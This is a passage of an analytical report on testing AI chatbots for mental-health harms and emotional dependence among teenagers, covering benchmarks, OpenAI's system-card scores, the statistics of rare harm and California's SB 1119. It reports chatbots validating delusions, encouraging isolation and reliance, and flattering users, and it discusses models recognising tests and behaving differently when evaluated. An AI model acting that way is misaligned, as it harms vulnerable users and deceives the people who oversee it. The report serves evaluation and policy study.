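Weilnhammer and colleagues compared grader models from two companies and found that their scores were closely correlated (0.9). The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, though both models could still make the same mistakes. Liao and colleagues used a weaker check. Six experts approved their grader's definitions of harmful behaviour, but this doesn't show that the grader applied them correctly.

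### What independent tests have found

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions in autumn 2025. They used teenage accounts on all but Claude, which doesn't offer them. All four generally responded well to a single explicit message about suicide, for example by giving a crisis line and encouraging the user to tell a trusted adult.

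The chatbots did much worse in longer conversations. After describing symptoms of psychosis, one tester told Gemini that she had made a tool that could predict the future. Gemini responded enthusiastically and asked how it worked. Meta AI noticed signs of an eating disorder but backed down when a tester blamed an upset stomach. Claude was the best at connecting scattered signs.

Common Sense Media concluded that teenagers should not use chatbots for emotional support. The tests are good evidence that chatbots miss things a psychiatrist would notice, but they didn't measure how using a chatbot affects teenagers, including those who would otherwise talk to nobody. The key findings also don't include failure rates, so it is hard to tell whether later models have improved. Common Sense Media's follow-up, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), covered more than 3,100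 exchanges with five AI therapy apps and rated one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

Liao and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of companion apps with general assistants. They ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each on the public versions of six products, including three Character.AI characters. An AI grader flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, shaming the user and displacing human contact.

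| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps were often warm, but they rarely referred users for help. When the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps made a crisis referral in 5% of conversations, compared with 83% for the general assistants. When the 13-year-old girl had a plan, the companion apps averaged 16 flags for harm per conversation, compared with about six for the general assistants. Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to minors by then, so its results for the two teenagers show what might happen to a child who gets past the age check.

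General assistants aren't automatically safer. Grok 4.3 fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but did about as badly as the companion apps. Even GPT-5.5 had a weakness that matters for attachment. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, most of the flags it received were for displacing human contact.

mPACT, a set of tests that mpathic (2026) launched in May 2026, uses people instead of simulated users. mpathic works directly with leading labs. For the suicide test, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 exchanges each, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Of the six models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, where a user might present the illness as discipline or fitness.

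GeekWire reports that the models generally avoided doing harm, but their responses in a crisis fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate. Labs pay mpathic for advice on improving their models, so it has reasons both to find serious but fixable problems and to avoid offending its customers. The broad result is still credible, since Common Sense Media found much the same without that conflict of interest.

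Vals AI is developing tests for young people, and one of the three topics they cover is unhealthy attachment. It hasn't published scores, because it is sharing the detailed results with policymakers first. Mock and Parham report that some failures began with ordinary requests, such as questions about drugs or symptoms, and that the models' answers gradually became overconfident. They also cite a study in which ten therapy and companion chatbots endorsed dangerous or unwise ideas from fictional teenagers in 19 of 60 cases.

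ImpactBench has the most direct results on dependence. The ten models it tested avoided the harmful behaviours in its emotional dependence section in only 35% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60%. Models almost always invited the user to continue or return, though such an invitation can be as mild as a closing question. More seriously, they avoided encouraging social isolation in only 23% of the conversations that tested for it.

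Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that models showed more unsafe emotional behaviour with teenagers than with adults, but their evidence is thin. They tested each behaviour in only 30 conversations per age group, so a 10-percentage-point gap is a difference of three conversations. Across the whole emotional dependence section, models showed no clear difference between the two groups in how well they avoided harmful behaviour. Across all topics, they did slightly better with teenagers.

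EUDAIMONIA suggests that labs can fix much of this. Grok 3 failed 67% of the checks, the most of any model, and 19 months later Grok 4.7 failed 14%, the fewest. GPT-6 Astra failed 19% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 29%. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made no difference. Two failures remained especially common across the 26 models: not mentioning that they are AIs when a user treats them as people, and presenting themselves as a substitute for human comfort. These results don't contradict Grok 4.3's poor showing in a crisis, since both the version and the harm were different, so a lab would need to test for both harms.

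Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in a test called KORA. KORA covers 25 kinds of risk to children, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of mental health risk in particular.

### Why a good score can mislead

All of these tests measure a chatbot's behaviour as a proxy for harm to a person. Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where you can see. Flattery is easier to count in a transcript than lost friendships. Some of the proxies have good support. In the British experiment by Kirk and colleagues, making a model seek a relationship made people more attached to it. There is much less evidence that imitating casual speech, which EUDAIMONIA counts as a violation, harms anyone.

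AI graders can also favour models from their own family. Huang and colleagues used a grader from Anthropic, then repeated the scoring with one from OpenAI and one from Google, and the ranking barely changed. The other tests need the same check. Liao and colleagues used only one grader, from OpenAI, and an OpenAI model came second. In ImpactBench, GPT-5.6 Luna was both the grader and one of the ten models tested, and it came second overall, behind GPT-5.6 Terra from the same family. These rankings may be accurate, but it would be easy to check by having another company's model grade the same transcripts.

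Many tests cover only the underlying model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sent their messages straight to the models, so they didn't test special modes for children or the effects of memory and other product features. A persona can also strongly affect how a chatbot responds. On Character.AI, the three characters tested ran on the same default model and all did badly, but in different ways. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the "Bully Cheerleader" shamed them more than four times per conversation, while the "Best Friend" almost never did.

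Testing the finished product solves this problem but creates others. Character.AI gives researchers no direct access for automated tests, according to the Center for Humane Technology, so they must use the public app. A company can also change its product without telling anyone, so results from outside tests may soon be out of date.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. It might then respond more cautiously than it would to a real child, or produce the bad behaviour that the test seems designed to find. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their simulated users typing errors and checked the conversations for leaked instructions, but they couldn't tell how often models detected the test. Using real messages, as Huang and colleagues did, probably makes detection less likely. People in their study couldn't tell the rewritten messages from the real ones, though a model might still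 be able to.

Finally, labs may train their models to do well on a particular test. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people start aiming for it. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, so a lab could have trained on them before the two best models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, came out that September. But the researchers had kept the 229 longer conversations secret, and the same two models did best on those too, so the improvement seems to be real.

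Even if the test questions are secret, a model could learn to show signs of good behaviour without behaving well. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user who felt that her sister didn't listen asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood her better. It correctly answered that an AI doesn't understand people as a human does. When she pressed the point, it described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The chatbot would have passed a test that checked only whether it admitted to being an AI.

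### Scoring the whole path and following the person

Morrin's main proposal is to score how a conversation develops instead of how it ends. A grader would rate every reply and record when the first warning sign appears, how long the problem lasts and whether the chatbot recovers. For the 14-year-old in the example, the rating would probably worsen on Friday, when the chatbot helps her turn down the cinema, which gives a lab a specific behavior to fix.

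Weilnhammer and colleagues have shown that this is practical. They rated more than 6,000 exchanges between simulated users and nine chatbots on 13 kinds of risk, and found that concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on. It increased earlier and more sharply when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or have it glorify their distress. Some conversations stayed safe, some got steadily worse, some became concerning almost immediately, and some recovered. The simulated user could end a conversation early once it had found a problem, so the later exchanges come from an unrepresentative set of conversations, which makes the average trend less certain.

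These conversations lasted at most ten exchanges, whereas real harmful ones can run to hundreds over days or weeks. Morrin suggests running some very long tests to check whether short tests predict their results. If models rank about the same after six exchanges as after 300, labs can mostly rely on the short tests.

A test also shouldn't automatically reward a refusal. Morrin notes that therapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends prematurely, and compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist walking out of the room. There is no proof that chatbot refusals do similar damage. But a grader could easily check whether the chatbot stays helpful until the user has somebody else to turn to, not only whether it declined.

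Testers can't determine a user's state of mind from a transcript, so Morrin also wants tests with real people. After a short conversation, participants would report how certain they feel, whether they want to keep chatting, and later how they slept. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to serve users' long-term well-being, proposes voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later to see whether people regret what they did or rely on the assistant more. It also recommends repeating scenarios after every update, which could reveal an increase in sycophancy before many people use the new version.

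For the most serious harms, Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and that patients donate their chat transcripts, linked to their health records where possible. Researchers could then begin to estimate how common these cases are.

### Why a trial before release can't rule out rare harm

Suppose a lab gives a new chatbot to 3,000 people for a month before release and nobody has a serious crisis. If the chatbot causes one in a proportion p of its users, the chance of seeing no cases is:

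(1 − p)^3,000

If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases in the trial would be about 5%. Researchers usually rule out rates that would make the result less likely than that, so the trial rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 but not lower ones. For any trial with no cases, the highest plausible rate is about 3 divided by the number of participants.

| Participants, with no cases | Highest plausible rate | Cases among a billion users |
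|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |

The right-hand column shows upper limits, and the true number could be zero. A trial of 3,000 people would be larger than almost any of the experiments on adults so far. Even if it found no serious cases, there could still be a million among a billion users, and 100,000 among the 100 million or so teenagers who use ChatGPT each week.

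The calculation also probably overstates the trial's ability to detect harm. It assumes that a month is long enough for the harm to appear and that the participants are as vulnerable as ordinary users, although a trial would probably exclude the teenagers at greatest risk.

It also assumes that nobody would have a crisis without the chatbot. Some people would, so the lab would need a comparison group. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people would have a crisis during the month anyway, and the chatbot raises this to 1.5 in 1,000. The lab would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

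The same arithmetic applies to simulated conversations. ImpactBench has three teenage conversations per model for each behaviour, and a model that passes all three could still fail up to 63% of the time. But a lab can run 3,000 simulated conversations far more easily than it can recruit 3,000 teenagers. That would measure precisely how often the chatbot's replies to an invented user fail, but not how many real users would come to harm.

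Trials with people are better suited to detecting common effects than rare ones. Kirk and colleagues needed only about 2,000 adults to detect the effects of a relationship-seeking model. A lab could look for early signs like these before release, but it would have to keep monitoring after launch to find out whether one user in 10,000 is in serious trouble.

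## What frontier labs test and publish now

When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, it had no test for emotional reliance, its term for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A year later it was testing new models with simulated users in distress, running separate tests for minors and reporting the results in its system cards. These cards give a good idea of how much a lab can measure before release, and they show that a worse score doesn't necessarily delay a launch.

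### The first scores for emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced two tests. One looks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The other, which OpenAI calls "mental health", covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. An AI grader decides whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that don't.

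| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user shows intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, user wants instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance fell from 49% to 2%. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on the update. People had been using the August model for weeks before OpenAI ran the two new tests on it.

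The scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would score better because the tests wouldn't cover them.

OpenAI reports that human experts found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o on 677 difficult mental health conversations. In the automated mental health test, which used more than 1,000 conversations, undesirable replies fell by about 90%. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures don't contradict each other, but the experts' result is a reason to be cautious about the 90% figure.

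In the card for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI describes both tests as part of its safety review before release. On the mental health test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model but better than the August one.

### Simulated conversations

These early tests used fixed conversations and scored only the chatbot's final reply. Newer models were getting close to full marks on some of them, so OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to whatever the chatbot writes and tries to draw out a bad reply. The grader checks every reply in the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, gives the scores for four models:

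| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 | 0.842 | 0.818 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.992 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.995 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.963 | 0.913 | 0.999 |

OpenAI never made a GPT-5.4 Instant, so GPT-5.3 Instant is the direct predecessor of GPT-5.5 Instant. (GPT-5.1's 0.976 for emotional reliance matches the October 2025 score only by coincidence, since the tests are different.)

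GPT-5.5 Instant has the lowest emotional reliance score of the four models. 3.7% of its replies broke the policy, about seven times its predecessor's 0.5%. On self-harm, the rate rose slightly from the predecessor's 7.6% to 8.7%, but it had been only 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI's commentary compares the new model with its immediate predecessor. If a lab makes only that comparison, small declines over several releases can add up to a large one without any single release looking bad.

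### What 0.963 means over a conversation

A score of 0.963 sounds high, but it applies to single replies, and a conversation contains many. Suppose that the chatbot sends 20 messages in a test conversation and that each has the same, independent chance of breaking the policy. The chance that the whole conversation stays clean is:

0.963^20 ≈ 0.47

The same calculation for GPT-5.3 Instant gives 0.995^20, or about 90%. A drop of three percentage points per reply would raise the share of these conversations that contain a violation from about a tenth to over half.

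However, the violations are almost certainly not independent. A chatbot that has just told a user that nobody else understands her is more likely to write something similar next, and some scenarios are harder than others.

The share of conversations that contain a violation depends heavily on how the violations cluster. At 3.7% per reply, a 20-reply conversation contains 0.74 violations on average. If no conversation had more than one, 74% of conversations would contain a violation. If violations occurred only in conversations where every reply was a violation, about 4% of conversations would contain one. Perhaps more realistically, if each affected conversation contained five violations, about 15% of conversations would be affected.

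These possibilities call for different fixes. One violation in most conversations suggests that the model is slightly too clingy by default, while a few very bad conversations suggest that some kinds of user can push it away from its usual behavior. OpenAI's grader has already marked every reply, so the company could easily publish the share of conversations with at least one violation and the number of messages in a typical conversation.

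A test that scores every reply may also miss harm that builds up gradually, like the harm to the girl who turned down the trip to the cinema.

### Everyday rates are much lower

The 3.7% figure comes from tests in which simulated users try to make the model fail. Most real users don't do that, so the figure doesn't mean that 3.7% of ChatGPT's ordinary replies encourage dependence. OpenAI describes its older fixed tests as closer to a "worst case", because they typically consist of very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, and the new model has to recover from those mistakes.

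To get a rough sense of the difference, we can combine the test score with OpenAI's 2025 estimate that 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened attachment. If the model broke the policy in 3.7% of its replies to those messages and in no others, the overall rate would be:

0.0003 × 0.037 ≈ 0.000011

This is about 11 replies per million. The figure could be too high, since real users who are attached to ChatGPT don't usually try to provoke it. It could also be too low, because a chatbot can encourage dependence in someone who hasn't shown signs of it yet.

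Even a rate this low would matter at ChatGPT's size. More than a billion people use it every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If each of them received 20 replies a week, about 220,000 replies a week would break the policy.

### A sevenfold rise that was not significant

OpenAI noted the fall in GPT-5.5 Instant's emotional reliance score and called it not statistically significant, meaning that a difference this large could plausibly be due to chance. That is surprising for a sevenfold rise in violations, and it suggests that the test was small.

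Suppose that each model produced n independent replies. The rise is 0.032 and the average violation rate is 0.021, so by the usual approximation the rise becomes significant when:

0.032 ÷ √(2 × 0.021 × 0.979 ÷ n) = 1.96

This gives a sample size of about 154 replies, or closer to 200 with an exact test, which suits such small counts better. OpenAI's test must therefore have contained fewer replies than this, or the replies within each conversation were so similar that they provided no more information than 150 to 200 independent ones.

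The second explanation seems more likely. If the scores are simple shares of replies, a mental health score of 0.999 requires at least 667 replies, because a single violation in a smaller test would lower the score to 0.998 or less. If the emotional reliance test was about as large, the number of violations rose from roughly 3 to 25. That increase would be overwhelming evidence if the replies were independent, but not if most of the 25 came from two or three conversations.

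OpenAI may well be right that the change wasn't significant, but this is weak reassurance, because a test that can't distinguish a sevenfold rise from noise could miss a serious problem. OpenAI would need about 310 independent results per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. It doesn't state the sample size next to the scores, so readers have to infer it.

OpenAI also tried the model on live traffic and saw no increase in undesirable replies on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. Real conversations are a better guide to everyday use than simulated ones, but OpenAI gave no figures from the live trial, and some users already had the model by the time the results came in. A live trial might also be too small to reveal a problem that affects a few messages in a million. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the live results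 differed from those of its other tests.

### GPT-6 and the tests for minors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model did better than the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three kinds of simulated conversation. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which followed later that month, did about as well as their predecessors.

The card also covers conversations in which no single message reveals that the user is thinking about self-harm or violence, but the conversation as a whole does. OpenAI ran these tests with and without a safeguard that gathers warning signs from a user's separate conversations. Astra improved significantly on every set. This addresses one of the weaknesses outside testers had found, which is that chatbots often miss illnesses whose signs emerge gradually.

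OpenAI also trained Astra to follow its stricter rules for minors. With a system prompt alone, the model would be more likely to stop following them in a long conversation.

The tests for minors cover six topics: self-harm, emotional reliance, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. They use difficult examples derived from real conversations. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods or dangerous activities.

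OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors on. The scores therefore don't apply to a 15-year-old whom the age-prediction system has misclassified as an adult. Running the same examples with the protections off would show how much that error matters, and would cost very little.

OpenAI has since added MentalHealthBench, which it developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to test whether replies are helpful as well as safe. The benchmark covers more than emergencies, including conversations about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or how to support a friend. The wider coverage matters for minors because most teenagers who confide in a chatbot are not in immediate danger. OpenAI has published the benchmark, so other companies can run it, but they can also train their models on it.

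Both OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, include MentalHealthBench alongside the tests for minors and the simulated conversations. OpenAI's main tests now look like this:

| Test | Harms | Separate test for minors? | What counts towards the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficult conversations | Self-harm and other banned content | No | The final reply |
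| Simulated conversations | Mental health, emotional reliance, self-harm | No | Every reply |
| Under-18 tests | Six topics, including emotional reliance | Yes | How well the model follows the rules for teenagers |
| MentalHealthBench | Everyday difficulties as well as emergencies | Not its main purpose | Helpfulness and safety |

None of the descriptions of the simulated conversations mentions the users' ages. Labs could usefully combine the second and third rows by simulating a 14-year-old who returns over several evenings and using a grader that applies the rules for teenagers.

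### Does Astra know it is being tested?

OpenAI has measured how often its models recognise a test, though the tests were coding tasks. It replayed tens of thousands of its employees' requests to its coding agent and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. These signs appeared in 8.8% of Astra's runs and 2.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% of the employees' original sessions.

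If Astra is also better at recognising a simulated teenager, some of its improvement on the mental health tests may come from behaving better when it recognises a test. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so these rates are probably too low.

OpenAI has a partial check for this. When it compared GPT-6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding tasks, it excluded every case in which any of the models had shown signs of recognising the test. GPT-6 Sol still had 37% fewer serious failures, almost the same reduction as when those cases were included. The company could do the same with its emotional reliance conversations and publish the results with and without the excluded cases.

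### What outside testers found

The Youth AI Safety Institute judged OpenAI's protections for minors much more harshly than OpenAI did. It tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and in October it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the teen mode. The institute asked OpenAI to stop marketing the product and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe.

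The institute's verdict and OpenAI's scores can both be right. OpenAI reported that a new model did better than an old one by OpenAI's own rules, but that doesn't mean it did well enough. The institute applied its own standard to the whole product, including parental alerts, which a test of the model can't cover. But the institute's overall rating combines very different failures, so it is a poor guide to emotional dependence.

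Transluce, an independent research lab, has run a much larger set of simulated conversations. In August 2026 it published results for 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. The simulated users were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled when a user asked for fiction or roleplay about suicide. Axios reports a similar result from mpathic's clinician-designed tests, in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases.

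Transluce, an independent lab, ran more than 50,000 conversations across 77 variants, or about 650 per variant. If the conversations are reasonably independent, 650 is about twice as many as OpenAI would need to detect a rise like the one in GPT-5.5 Instant. Since Transluce could test 77 variants at this scale, cost is not a good reason for a frontier lab to run only a small test on one.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, which made the simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions of the models sold to developers. Most outside testers use the developer versions because they are easier to automate, but teenagers use the apps. Transluce also tested Meta's models but doesn't mention similar help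 from Meta.

This kind of access lets someone other than the company test the chatbot that teenagers use. Parents have little reason to trust a company's account of its own chatbot, and an outsider without access may end up testing something no teenager uses. But Transluce still depended on the companies' cooperation, and a lab with worse results might be less willing to cooperate.

Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million real Claude conversations is better evidence of how common dependence is than any simulated test, but it covers models that people were already using. A lab could use such data to write tests for its next model. OpenAI does roughly this when it builds tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly.

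### Which results can stop a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It doesn't track mental health or emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still lists the same three risks.

According to the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and cybersecurity, so the framework required extra safeguards in both areas before release. When the model's emotional reliance score fell to the lowest of the four models, OpenAI responded with more monitoring. OpenAI set no minimum score for the test, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a score of 0.90 or even 0.80 would have delayed the launch.

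A statistically significant decline doesn't necessarily stop a release either. GPT-5.5 Instant did significantly worse than its predecessor on sexual content (0.806 against 0.857) and gore (0.703 against 0.867). OpenAI released it with an additional filter for graphic sexual material and further restrictions for users it believes to be minors. This may have been sensible, since a filter can catch explicit content the model produces. A filter for emotional dependence would be much harder to build, because each message may be harmless on its own.

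Before OpenAI made Astra widely available to its own staff as a coding agent, it introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which a model must pass before it can proceed. It also paused internal work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. A similar rule for emotional reliance would need a minimum score and a larger test, but no new technology.

The framework omits mental health partly because of how OpenAI defines the risks it tracks. In the April 2025 version, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A tracked risk must also be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Emotional dependence seems to fit these criteria poorly, because it develops slowly and a company can update a chatbot that encourages it. But a product with a billion users could seriously harm thousands of them even if the risk to each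 was tiny, and an update would not remedy deaths that had already occurred.

OpenAI used to track a somewhat closer risk, persuasion, but dropped it from the framework in that same version. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, to cover models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A chatbot that talks a teenager out of seeing her friends is manipulative in the ordinary sense, but the threshold is about large-scale harm, so a lab could easily conclude that such a chatbot falls well below it. The frameworks that Anthropic, Meta and xAI published in 2025 also concentrated on catastrophic misuse or loss of control over AI.

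## What the law requires before release

Labs can currently decide whether to test a chatbot for emotional dependence and what to do about a bad result. That will partly change on 1 July 2027, when most of California's new law SB 1119 takes effect. The law, also called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, requires companies to assess the risks to minors before they offer a new companion chatbot. It seems to be the closest American law has come to requiring pre-release testing for this kind of harm, but it lets companies choose the tests and sets no minimum score.

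### How California got there

SB 243 became California's first companion chatbot law on 13 October 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). It sets rules for chatbots already in use, such as a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, but does not require testing.

A stricter bill from the same year, AB 1064, would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that is "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence (California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025)). This standard is very demanding because a determined tester can eventually get almost any model to misbehave. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* reports that one trade group called parts of the bill "subjective" and expected a wave of lawsuits. The head of another trade group, which Google helps fund, argued that nearly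 every AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he worried that it could amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accused the industry of putting profit ahead of children in her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025).

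Three months later, AB 1064's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2026), announced that it and OpenAI would back a single ballot measure on AI and children. Other child-safety groups criticised the measure and wanted the legislature to handle the issue, so the two halted it, and lawmakers built SB 1119 on its framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive. A startup group complained about the cost to small firms.

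The final bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) specifically endorses the duty to find and address risks before release. OpenAI already runs separate tests for minors, so this duty will probably cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. The final bill also suited OpenAI better than the June draft, which would have made chatbots delete minors' conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory. Under the final law, 16- and 17-year-olds can have memory by default if the operator adds suitable controls. In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI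 (2026) praised lawmakers for preserving "responsible uses of memory", which it says helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. That may be true, but memory can also make a chatbot more sycophantic.

### What counts as harm

The chaptered text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, defines four kinds of "covered harm" that a child's use of a companion chatbot might cause:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
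- "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child"
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

Suicide and self-harm presumably count as physical harm, so they don't have to meet the stricter test for psychological harm. Emotional dependence probably does have to meet it. A teenager who panics whenever the app is down and has stopped going to school might well qualify, but one who has quietly dropped her friends and feels fine might not, because her harm would be hard to call severe.

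Companies and prosecutors could also disagree about what "reasonable child" means. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have acted or reacted, rather than how a particular person did. A company could argue that its chatbot harms only children who were already depressed, and that a reasonable child would have been fine. A prosecutor could reply that many ordinary children go through a lonely or miserable year. If the company's argument succeeded, the law would not protect many of the minors who seem most drawn to these chatbots. The June draft would have required companies to consider children's known vulnerabilities and how risks differ by age, but the final text doesn't mention either.

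The law deals with attachment more directly in a separate list of 14 things that operators must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot doing with minors. The list includes:

- claiming to be conscious, capable of emotion or human
- simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
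- using excessive praise or flattery
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

Researchers suspect that most of these behaviours encourage attachment, and a company can test for all of them with simulated users. The company is responsible for limiting flattery even without proof that it has harmed anyone. The last item covers more than emotional dependence, and a chatbot might break it by telling a sad 14-year-old "I'm here whenever you want to talk".

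### The assessment before release

From July 2027, an operator must complete a "comprehensive risk assessment" before it makes a new or substantially modified companion chatbot available in California. The assessment has to contain:

- a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm
- a high-level description of how the operator evaluated those harms
- citations to the public benchmarks and research it consulted
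- a description of any tests that don't rely on public benchmarks
- a description of any child-safety organisation, expert or researcher who helped it to develop new methods.

An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This would apply to a company that ran only OpenAI's MentalHealthBench. The rule is useful because a public benchmark may not suit a particular product, and a model may have trained on its questions.

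The law doesn't prescribe any test for covered harms. An operator could score single replies or simulate a teenager over several weeks, with or without the chatbot's persona and memory. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the operator must test for every harm, since it requires a summary of the results of "any evaluation". However, it would be difficult to call an assessment comprehensive if it didn't include a test for each one.

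The only test the law specifies concerns the settings. By 2028, and every two years after that, operators must check that representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

The law also sets no score at which an operator has to hold a chatbot back. The operator must "reasonably mitigate" any risk that its assessment identifies. One earlier draft included a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to a minor, but the final law does not include it. Because the duty to mitigate applies to identified risks, a company that tests less thoroughly may have fewer risks to mitigate. The audits and the threat of prosecution are supposed to discourage companies from testing less.

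GPT-5.5 Instant shows how much room this leaves. If the law had been in force in May 2026, OpenAI would have had to finish an assessment before releasing the model, and the assessment would presumably have included the fall in the model's emotional reliance score. OpenAI could have argued that the fall wasn't statistically significant and that it planned to monitor the model after launch. A prosecutor could have answered that monitoring detects harm but doesn't reduce it. The law doesn't settle who would be right, and it wouldn't automatically have stopped the release in either case.

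Two definitions also affect how often companies must write these assessments. A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes" how a chatbot functions or performs. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy in April 2025 would probably count, but a company might describe a similar change as a minor adjustment of tone. An operator can also write a single assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots. This is sensible for two nearly identical versions of one assistant but riskier for an app with thousands of characters, since characters that share a model can fail in different ways.

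The final law is stricter than the June draft in one respect and weaker in several others:

| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| When the assessment is due | By 1 July 2027 | Before each new or substantially modified chatbot, from 1 July 2027 |
| What it must consider | Likelihood of harm, differences by age, known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, among other things | Results of any evaluations, and the methods |
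| Independent audits | Every year, once the Attorney General had written rules | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Researchers' access | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | None |

Linking the assessment to each release is an improvement because a company can still change the product at that point. But a chatbot already on sale in June 2027 needs no assessment until its operator substantially modifies it. This matters little for ChatGPT, which changes every few months, but a rarely updated companion app could avoid an assessment for years.

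### Who checks the company's work

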